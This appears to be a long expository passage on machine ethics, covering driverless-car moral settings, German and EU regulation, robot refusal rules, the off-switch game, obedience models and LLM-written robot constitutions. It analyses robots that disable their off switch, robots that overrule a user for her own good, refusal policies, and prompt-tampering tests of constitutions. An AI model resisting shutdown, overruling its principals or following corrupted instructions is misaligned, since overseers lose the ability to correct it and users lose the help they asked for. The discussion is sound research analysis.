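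The case for the knob also depends on one person owning the car, riding in it and bearing the risk. In a driverless taxi, the company owns the car and the passenger changes with each trip. A parent who sets the knob chooses for the children in the car too.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that passengers would be worse off if they could choose their own car's moral setting. They based this on the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. They wanted the state to require the same setting in every car, one that minimises the harm to all people affected.

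Suppose two owners, A and B, each choose a setting before they know what accidents they will face. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better chance of survival. Each pair lists A's number first.

| | B minimises total harm | B protects only its occupant |
|---|---|---|
| **A minimises total harm** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A protects only its occupant** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B's car minimises harm, A gets 3 by choosing the same setting and 4 by choosing the selfish one, because B's car will sometimes sacrifice B for A but A's car will never do the same for B. If B's car is selfish, A gets 1 with the harm-minimising setting and 2 with the selfish one. Each owner does better with the selfish setting whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 2, although they could have had 3 if both cars minimised harm. A promise wouldn't help, since each would gain by breaking it.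 A law requiring the harm-minimising setting gives both of them 3.

The extra deaths occur when cars save fewer people than they could. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example from Gogoll and Müller in which one car carries two people, another carries one, and only one car can escape. If the cars are programmed to minimise harm, the car with two people escapes and one person dies. If each car is programmed to protect its own occupants and luck decides which escapes, an average of 1.5 people die.

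The argument assumes, among other things, that owners care only about their own survival. The 36 per cent of Robohub's respondents who chose the wall apparently didn't, and for such people the selfish setting isn't worth 4. Gogoll and Müller replied that even moral owners would eventually switch to it once they noticed others taking advantage of them. That seems plausible for people who cooperate if others do, but not for a grandmother who would always die for a child.

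The players also have to be alike. Somebody who always drives alone is more often in the car with fewer people, so the mandatory setting will sacrifice her more often than a parent with a full car. She might prefer a world of selfish cars to one of harm-minimising cars, and then the state can't tell her that the rule is for her own good. (Gogoll and Müller considered whether people would share cars to avoid becoming targets, which would at least help the environment.)

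Pedestrians don't fit the prisoner's dilemma because they have no setting to choose, but selfish cars make them worse off. This is a better reason for regulation than the dilemma, since it holds even if every owner is content. Gogoll and Müller left open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles, and whether lives should count equally regardless of age.

Even "minimise harm" has more than one meaning. Contissa and colleagues compared two readings in a case where driving on has a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian and swerving has a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths drives on, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. A car that follows the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal, based on John Rawls's work, protects whoever faces the worst prospect, so it swerves to reduce the highest individual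 risk from 90 to 60 per cent. Contissa and colleagues preferred driving on. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would have a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car drove on and a 45 per cent chance if it swerved.

### Cars that people approve of and cars they would buy

A mandatory setting saves lives only if people accept cars that have it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan tested this in online surveys of Americans, published as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when participants imagined buying a car, they preferred one that protected its passengers, though they wanted other people to ride in self-sacrificing cars.

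Respondents also disliked the obvious remedy, a law requiring driverless cars to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Most of the safety benefit comes from replacing human drivers, so a law that deters buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year. If everyone used driverless cars, there would be 110 deaths with cars that put their passengers first and 100 with cars that minimise deaths. If 60 per cent of drivers switch to the first kind, about 466 people die each year. If the law requires the second kind and only 20 per cent switch, 820 die.

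The surveys are weak evidence that a mandate would have this effect. Participants had just read about cars that kill their owners, and they weren't spending any money. A real buyer wouldn't hear about such cases from a dealer, and would probably think more about price and the overall risk of dying. The surveys do support the more modest claim, made by Contissa and colleagues, that manufacturers who are free to choose will favour the passenger, since passengers, unlike pedestrians, choose which car to buy or rent.

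### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also worked on a much larger survey, the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge accidents involving a driverless car with failed brakes. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, 2.3 million volunteers went through nearly 40 million scenarios. Edmond Awad of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the team, which published the results in *Nature* in October 2018.

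Visitors chose between two outcomes in each scenario. The outcomes differed in features such as the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The website varied these features at random, so the team could estimate how much each one raised a character's chance of being spared. Visitors most strongly favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

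Inside Science reported that preferences varied by country. Awad's team sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their average answers. The Western cluster included North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, China and several Muslim countries, and favoured the young less strongly. The Southern cluster included France and much of Latin America, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The averages describe only people who visited a website, so they can't support the larger claims roboticists had made about national culture.

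The visitors chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly young, educated men. A sample of millions doesn't correct for this. Few people over 80 took part, for example, though they would have had good reason to object to the preference for the young.

The design also influenced the answers. A visitor who thought age should make no difference still had to pick a victim. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that, when given the option, most people preferred cars to treat everyone equally. A public consultation can have the same flaw if officials leave out the best answer.

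Even a perfect sample would only show what people prefer, and, as van de Poel warned, people can value something unjust. Tomislav Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, drew a comparison with capital punishment, where a referendum can decide whether the practice is legal but not whether it is right. The survey is more useful for predicting which rules will meet resistance. For example, a regulator who bans age as a criterion will have to explain the ban to many people.

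### Cars that do not choose between lives

Bracanović rejected both a knob that lets passengers choose a car's ethics and a setting mandated by the state. He argued that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means to the passenger's survival, without their consent. A mandatory setting does the same to whoever the state's rule sacrifices, and it takes a life-and-death moral decision away from the person facing it. He compared the mandatory setting to the philosopher John Harris's imagined "survival lottery", in which doctors kill healthy people picked at random by a computer and use each person's organs to save several patients. He argued that even someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible should worry about the fear such a scheme would cause.

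The comparison goes too far because the lottery takes people who are in no danger, while the passenger in the tunnel is already part of the accident. But the reluctance that Bonnefon and colleagues found suggests that people would be uneasy in a car that might sacrifice them.

Bracanović wanted cars to have no preprogrammed rule for choosing one life over another. Such a car must still do something when its brakes can't stop it in time. If an engineer programs it to brake and stay in its lane, the engineer has decided that it will protect the passenger and kill the child in the tunnel. The advantage of this default is that the engineer hasn't ranked anyone by age, number or who paid for the car. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) listed two other ways to avoid choosing. The car could pick at random, although then nobody could be held responsible for the choice. Public authorities could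 instead build roads where such conflicts don't arise, and a barrier at the tunnel would be better than any setting in the car.

All of these arguments assume that the car can identify who is in front of it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept switching between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle. Ordinary driving presents more realistic moral choices, as many of the philosophers and engineers in Scientific American's article argued. For example, a designer must decide how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist. Moving half a metre to the left makes the cyclist safer but the people in an oncoming car slightly less safe. Cars apply the designer's choice thousands of times a day, usually without anybody dying.

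### Germany's rules

Germany was the first country to write rules for such cases into law. In 2016 the transport ministry appointed an ethics commission under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, which published twenty rules in 2017. The rules put protecting human life before protecting animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The ban on distinguishing by age contradicts one of the strongest preferences that the Moral Machine recorded a year later, which was to spare the young.

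The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. As Bracanović quotes it, "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other", and it's impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several. It also objected that a state-mandated answer to these dilemmas would be paternalistic. Yet it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The two positions can be reconciled if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, but an engineer still has to decide what the car does when three people are on the left and one is on the right. Another rule forbids people who create a traffic risk to sacrifice those who have no part in it, which would exclude the egoistic end of the knob.

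Parliament turned part of this into binding law with the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021. A vehicle without a driver must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If damage is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at risk and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers a human life, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

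The act doesn't specify whether the car should save the larger number, or what it should do in the tunnel, where the only relevant difference between the two people is that one is inside the car. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". It is reasonable to leave some cases out, since legislators can't list every accident. But a manufacturer has to program some behaviour, so the decision returns to the designer, whose authority Millar had questioned.

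The EU partly filled this gap in 2022 with rules for approving fully automated vehicles. They repeat the ban on weighing personal characteristics and add that a car may not prioritise the protection of people inside it over that of people outside. A manufacturer that wants this approval can't sell a car with an egoistic setting, even if its customers want one. The rules still don't require the car to minimise deaths. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 measures safety against careful and competent human drivers and doesn't rank victims. The government planned to implement the system fully in 2027.

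### Combining several stakeholders' norms

A vehicle's moral rules can come from its owner, regulators and the public together. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019), by Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre, proposes a way to combine them. The Jiminy, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, is a software component that advises a machine what to do. It stores each stakeholder's norms separately, builds arguments from them and determines which arguments survive. An argument survives if no other argument attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers.

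Take an invented case in which a passenger in a driverless taxi has chest pains and tells it to take him to hospital. The quickest way is along a bus lane. The stored norms are:

- **Passenger:** in an emergency, take the quickest route to a hospital.
- **City:** stay out of the bus lane, unless the ambulance service directs the vehicle to use it.
- **Manufacturer:** if a passenger reports an emergency, call the ambulance service and follow its directions.

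The Jiminy can go through up to three stages:

1. It compares the stakeholders' separate arguments. The passenger's argument for the bus lane and the city's argument against it attack each other, so neither survives. The manufacturer's argument for calling the ambulance service has no opponent, so the taxi makes the call.
2. It pools the norms and looks for new arguments. If the dispatcher directs the taxi to use the bus lane, the manufacturer's norm requires the taxi to follow that direction and the city's exception makes it lawful. Together they defeat the city's objection, and the taxi uses the lane. Neither stakeholder's norms would have produced this argument alone.
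3. If the conflict remains, perhaps because the dispatcher doesn't answer, it applies a rule about which stakeholder takes priority in that situation. If the city has priority on traffic matters, the taxi stays out of the lane.

This method improves on a single knob. Many conflicts disappear once somebody notices that one party's rule has an exception that another party's rule can satisfy, and the passenger can later be given an explanation based on the record of arguments. But the norms must be precise enough for a program, and the method can consider only stakeholders whose norms have been entered. This example, for instance, leaves out any cyclist whom the taxi endangers in the bus lane.

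In the tunnel, pooling is unlikely to help, because no exception saves both people. The Jiminy would then apply its priority rule directly. Liao and colleagues' method can apply that rule consistently, but somebody must first decide whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the state takes priority.

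## 2015–2026: when a robot should obey, refuse or wait for a human

A person can order a robot to do something its rules forbid. Operator control suggests that the robot should obey, while embedded ethics suggests that it should sometimes refuse. It could also wait for a human to decide. Since 2015, researchers have tried to work out when each response is right, and a few have tested how people react to a robot that refuses.

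### Five conditions for accepting an order

People turn down requests for many reasons, from inability to moral qualms. Most robots that could refuse at all could cite only ignorance or inability, so Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity.** It is physically able to do it.
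3. **Priority and timing.** It can do it now.
4. **Social role.** Its relationship to the speaker gives it a duty to do it.
5. **Permissibility.** Doing it would not violate a norm.

Operator control depends on the fourth condition and embedded ethics on the fifth. Briggs and Scheutz combined the two in a logical rule, under which the robot adopts an order as a goal if it has a duty to carry it out and no permission not to:

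$$\text{duty}(\text{order}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{permission}(\text{not order}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{goal}(\text{order})$$

The robot has a duty to obey a supervisor's order, unless only an administrator may give that order. It may decline to do anything that could possibly harm anyone, including itself.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule on a Nao robot standing at an edge it could fall from. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, the robot treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when ordered again. In another demonstration, it declined an order because the speaker lacked the authority to give it. These were proofs of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz wanted more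 systematic tests.

The published rules include no check on whether the person who promises to catch the robot can do so or intends to. That matters little when the only risk is that the robot falls. In The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no*, Scheutz described more dangerous orders, such as telling a car to reverse when a dog is asleep behind it, or a kitchen robot to pick up a knife and walk forward while standing behind a chef. The car shouldn't set aside its safety rule just because the driver says the dog will move.

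Under these rules, the outcome also depends heavily on the roles that the developer assigns. In the skipped pill case, the daughter has ordered the robot to report everything and the mother has asked it to tell nobody. The robot could probably do either, as long as it is online and isn't helping the mother out of bed at the time. If the developer makes both women supervisors, the robot has a duty to report and a duty not to. In the usual logic of duties, a duty not to report implies permission not to report, so the daughter's order fails the test. The mother's order fails for the same reason. The robot adopts neither goal and stays silent by default, which is also what the mother asked for.

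A developer could reverse this outcome without changing any moral rule by making the daughter the administrator and reserving decisions about reports for her. The safety condition could also reverse it, because the robot may refuse the mother's request for silence if missing the pill might harm her. But "possibly" harmful is such a low threshold that the robot might also refuse to keep quiet about a missed vitamin tablet.

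In their later paper, Arnold and Scheutz noted that researchers had already studied how a robot could refuse a command. They said that how to rank the interests of several people was the more realistic ethical problem.

### The off-switch game

A robot can also leave the decision to a human, but it may have a reason not to. A machine can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off, so it may try to prevent that even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better to leave its off switch working.

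Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to the human, which may be negative. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch.

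A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is greater, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Its average, or expected value *E*, therefore can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

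The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect if it decides alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan gains a little by waiting, because the human will stop it in the other 1 per cent of cases.

Real operators make mistakes, which lowers the value of waiting for them. In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. A robot that acts alone gains 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If it waits for a perfect operator, who allows the good action and stops the bad one, it averages 9. An operator who errs at a rate *e* loses 9*e* by stopping good actions and 2*e* by allowing bad ones, so waiting averages 9 − 11*e*. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a robot that is less sure.

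| Chance of +10 | Chance of −20 | Acting alone | Switching off | Waiting | Waiting is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11*e* | 2/11 (about 18%) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 3/7 (about 43%) |

The less certain robot should accept a much worse operator. A robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

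The fixed error rate in the table is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the operator errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

where a larger *β* means worse judgement. If *β* is 5, she wrongly stops the +10 action 12 per cent of the time but allows the −20 action less than 2 per cent of the time. This seems right for an attentive person who finds close calls difficult. It is wrong for an operator who isn't looking, as when Rafaela Vasquez was watching her phone in the seconds before Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg.

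For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, they derived a general formula for the advantage of waiting:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 S - |\mu|\,C$$

Here *μ* is the robot's best estimate of *U* and *σ* measures its uncertainty. *S* is how strongly the human's decision responds to *U*, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human doesn't press the switch at random, and the second is what it would lose if the human did.

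In the team's calculations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how too much uncertainty gives a robot a strong incentive to ask first but makes it too inefficient to be useful.

The result also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the robot's deference is "hostage to the information architecture". A home robot that can search medical websites has another source of information, so the result gives its owner less assurance that the robot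 will wait for her.

### Obeying an order or working out what someone wants

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow or stop the robot's plan. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the human give orders and compares two robots. One always carries out the latest order, while the other treats every order as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its estimate.

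Suppose a woman asks her robot for her walking frame every morning, but one day, half asleep, she tells it to take the frame away. A robot that obeys every order takes it away, while one that acts on its own estimate of what she wants probably leaves it within reach. Milli and colleagues proved that the second robot does better on average if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is accurate. With an accurate model, the robot should obey every order only if she never makes a mistake. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own estimate, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because bad orders give it less information.

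The robot's estimate of what a person wants can also be a worse guide than the person's order. In the model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights from the person's orders. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did less damage, because they made the robot more obedient and it still learned the right weights eventually.

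In the case of the skipped pill, suppose the robot's model includes the mother's health and how quickly help would arrive, but not her privacy. By those measures, reporting the missed pill is at least as good as staying silent. Unless the robot infers that she wants to be ill, it can explain her request for secrecy only as a mistake, so it overrules her for what it takes to be her own good.

Milli and colleagues proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates what it would have done if each order were its only evidence. With the right estimation method, the calculated action should almost always match the order. If it often doesn't, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. In a real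 home, though, ten orders about tea and blinds might not reveal that the model leaves out privacy.

Milli and colleagues wanted robots to eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they advised designers to err on the side of obedience until robots had better models of people. This advice is sound for a robot with one owner, but it doesn't help a robot choose between the mother and the daughter.

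### One human and one value

Both models include only one human, whose value the robot tries to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed a second human among the complications they left for future work. If a report about the pill is worth +5 to the daughter and −5 to the mother, the off-switch result implies that the robot should wait for whichever woman's value it is maximising. The daughter would allow the report, but the mother would stop it. The mathematics gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working, but the developer still has to choose which woman the robot defers to.

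The models don't include bystanders. A passenger who would let her car run over a pedestrian to save herself can be perfectly rational in the models' sense, since she allows what is good for her. A designer could define *U* as the value to everyone affected, but somebody would then have to decide how to weigh those people against each other, and the person at the switch might have little reason to press it for a stranger's sake.

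Waiting also takes time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version of the game that subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring. In the first row of the table above, waiting for a perfect operator is worth 2 more than acting alone, so a delay penalty above 2 makes waiting the worse choice. The assumption that switching off is worth 0 can also be wrong, for example when a robot is halfway through lifting a patient.

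### Which refusals a user may override

More recent work assumes that robots should sometimes refuse and looks at the details. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argued that AI systems that work with people should be capable of "intelligent disobedience", because following instructions without question can be counterproductive or unsafe. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, considered why a machine might refuse an order and what a person may do after a refusal. They thought that a robot should always give its reasons, and that people should have the last word in some cases:

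| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a robot's refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. This would require a record like the one in Arkin's military design. If the robot refused on ethical or legal grounds, she must also argue the point with it.

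The best part of the scheme is its ban on overriding a robot's refusal when that refusal protects other people. Slavkovik and colleagues reasoned that a worker standing near an industrial robot can't consent to a risk in the way the robot's operator can. In one of their examples, a patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. The robot goes to the second patient, and the first can't order it back.

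The paper is less consistent about danger to the user. Under its table, users can override refusals that protect only themselves, as a surgeon might when she judges a risky approach necessary. But the cases where the user should have no choice include a robot guide dog that won't lead its blind owner into the path of a car running a red light. The difference may be that the surgeon knows about the danger and the blind owner doesn't. Whether the user knows about the risk would be a better test than the one in the table.

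The rule for unethical orders is the weakest part. In one example, an assistant refuses to send fraudulent emails, but the user could override the refusal by accepting liability. The recipients can't consent either, so the argument that protects the factory worker should also protect them. In the pill case, a robot might refuse to disclose the mother's secret as unethical. The daughter could then force the disclosure by accepting liability for a harm that falls on her mother, unless the developer had classed the disclosure as a danger to another person.

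Slavkovik and colleagues even allowed for a robot that restricts its operator. A car that has had too many accidents at night under human control could refuse to let a person drive after dark. Whether a company may sell such a car also depends on any legal duty to let humans intervene.

### How people judge a robot that refuses

Refusals are useful only if people tolerate them. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argued in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (2021) that the wording of a refusal matters as well as the decision. For *When Robots Say No* (2025), Kuzmenko and Shvai showed 54 people ten short written scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot complied, refused with an expression of concern, or refused and offered a safer alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average trust was 2.84 when the robot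 complied, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

The gap is large, but all the orders were clearly dangerous and every refusal came with a reason, so the ratings don't measure how people react when a robot refuses something they consider reasonable. The participants were 22 on average and mostly lived in Ukraine. An 84-year-old woman whose robot won't keep her secret might rate it much lower.

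Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained programs to handle risky orders from simulated people. A rule stopped one program from obeying when the risk seemed high. In familiar conditions, 1.3 per cent of risky orders still ended in harm because the program obeyed. With unfamiliar people and less reliable information, that figure rose to 8.3 per cent, even though the program refused about twice as often. The abstract's claim that this kind of rule "eliminates" unsafe compliance is therefore too strong. Another program did considerably worse when it could no longer ask for clarification or suggest an alternative, so robots probably need options besides obeying and refusing.

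People may also blame a robot for inaction. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), a repairman asks an assistant whether to divert a runaway train, which would kill one miner but save four. When the assistant advised against it, participants gave a robot assistant 5.3 out of 10 for blame and a human one 3.4. The study tested advice rather than refusal, and it left out the 39 per cent of participants in the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot.

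Sometimes a robot must do more than refuse. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, as planners for a simulated household robot. In one of the 750 scored episodes, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. To pass, the robot must refuse and also move the cup out of the child's reach.

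The leading models succeeded least often in the set of episodes about managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. An episode from another part of the benchmark resembles the pill case. A man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, and she asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the surprise, hints at it or lies. Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome, and it is easy to agree on one when the secret is a harmless surprise. To score a robot on the mother's secret, they would have had to decide whether she or her daughter was right.

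## 2024–2026: written constitutions for robots run by AI models

Because the AI models that Kim and colleagues tested as household planners can read, a developer who uses one can write a moral rule in plain English and add it to the text that the model receives before it plans. She no longer has to turn the rule into logic, as Briggs and Scheutz did, or into a score, as Vanderelst and Winfield did. Such rules are called a "robot constitution". So far, engineers and AI models have written most of them, although the name suggests a founding law that a people has agreed on.

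### How the rules reach the robot

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a constitution on a fleet of robots in its offices. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, wanted the robots to find their own tasks and so collect training data. Each person supervised three to five robots and could not steer them all. A robot with one arm, a camera and wheels went through these steps:

1. It drove to a spot with objects on view.
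2. A vision-language model received the camera image, described the scene in words and listed some objects, such as soap and a sponge.
3. A language model, which handles only text, received a prompt with the robot's role, the constitution and the description. It proposed a list of tasks.
4. A language model received the constitution again, along with the proposed tasks. It matched each task to a way of doing it or rejected the task, usually naming the rule it broke.
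5. The system picked one accepted task at random. Separate software then moved the arm, or a person steered it.

The constitution therefore influences the plan but not the movement, since the software that moves the arm never receives it. The language model doesn't receive the image either, only a description of it. If the description leaves out a knife, the model can't apply a rule against touching knives.

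The constitution is short, and its three basic rules adapt Asimov's laws with two changes. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and they ranked the robot's self-protection above obedience. They worried more about people ordering a robot to damage itself than about a robot being too protective of itself. Under Google's ranking, the robot Speedy in Asimov's *Runaround* would have refused to approach the pool.

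Other rules exclude tasks that need two arms or that involve people, animals, sharp objects, electrical devices or anything heavier than a book. The last rule has a blank for a human command, such as "collect gardening tasks".

These rules suit a robot that practises picking things up in an office. A care robot could hardly work under them, because they rule out tasks that involve a human, such as handing a woman her pill. They also don't cover privacy or rank one person above another, so in practice the robot follows the instructions of whoever fills in the blank.

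### What the office robots' constitution prevented

To test the rules, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They counted how many of the tasks that got through were both safe and feasible:

| Where the constitution appeared | Safe and feasible tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| In the planning prompt | 35 of 50 (70%) |
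| In the planning and checking prompts | 25 of 30 (83%) |

In another test, the planner received a prompt that asked for harmful tasks, with examples such as poking someone with a pen. Only 27 per cent of the tasks it proposed were acceptable. After a check against the constitution, 87 per cent of the remaining tasks were acceptable. A separate check is therefore useful even when someone has tampered with the planner's instructions.

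The check worked less well in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the check caught 17 of them. It also rejected 28 suitable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for a human to perform by remote control, and the humans turned them down.

Ahn and colleagues concluded that putting rules in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them, so some human supervision was still needed. They kept a person within sight of the robots unless the area was fenced off, and they fitted a stop button and a limit on force. The embedded rules thus depended on the operator control called for in the 2006 European roadmap.

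This is still one of the few robot constitutions with a substantial record of use on real robots. The fleet made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months in four buildings. Around 95 per cent of these attempts used a scripted routine for picking up an object, so the robots rarely faced a choice that decent people would disagree about.

### Turning photographs and injury reports into rules

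Engineers who write rules by hand will miss dangers they haven't thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had AI models write the rules instead. They used the same process to build ASIMOV, a large set of test questions.

The process started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras on their heads. Google's Gemini model suggested a way to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated situations to fit the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dishes. In the same step, Gemini wrote rules to prevent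 the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Other questions came from American hospital records, which describe injuries in a line or two. Gemini turned 2023 reports into scenes narrated by the person about to get hurt. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether it is undesirable to forget the guard. Sermanet and colleagues also generated moral dilemmas and questions based on science fiction. They took some photographs themselves for questions whose answers depend on what is in the picture. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless advice for some objects but dangerous for others.

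The process produced far too many rules to use. The most successful way to shorten the list was to consider the rules one by one and keep a rule only if it covered something new and did not conflict with those already kept.

### How a model amends its own rules

A short rule usually has exceptions. A robot that may never injure a human could refuse to perform surgery that would save a patient's life. Sermanet and colleagues automated the search for such cases:

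1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be a mistake.
2. It writes an amendment that deals with the situation.
3. It repeats the process with the amended rule until it finds no further problem or reaches a set number of rounds.

The process replaced the absolute ban on injury in Asimov's First Law with a duty to minimise harm. After ten rounds, rules tended to become general and wordy.

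Suppose a rule requires the robot to respect people's privacy. A model might generate a scenario in which an old man hides that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, and amend the rule by adding "unless secrecy could endanger the person's health". The exception is reasonable, and many of Draper and Sorell's participants would probably have accepted something like it. But it would also decide the pill case by putting the mother's safety above her secrecy, and a language model would have generated both the problem and the answer. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before use and have the final say, but that safeguard depends on a reviewer noticing how much "could endanger" covers.

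### Agreement with whom

To score a constitution, Sermanet and colleagues showed Gemini a scene and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They compared its answers with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. With the best constitution, Gemini's answers matched the human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time. With another, agreement rose from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent after five rounds of amendment.

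Both figures are averages of two tests. In normal mode, Gemini simply answered the question. In adversary mode, the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. The separate results give a more modest picture:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
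| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the winning constitution did only about four percentage points better than no constitution, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no constitution. The model without a constitution was at a slight disadvantage because it had to judge whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is a vaguer question. Asimov's laws also performed worse after amendment. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so the winner's score was probably partly due to luck.

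Most of the benefit appears in adversary mode, which is a strange test because someone who corrupts a robot's instructions is unlikely to add that it must still obey its constitution. The result still supports one of the team's practical points, that specific rules withstand tampering better than vague ones. A model with an inverted idea of goodness can still detect whether a robot has left a fenced area, but it will misapply the rule "do what a good person would do".

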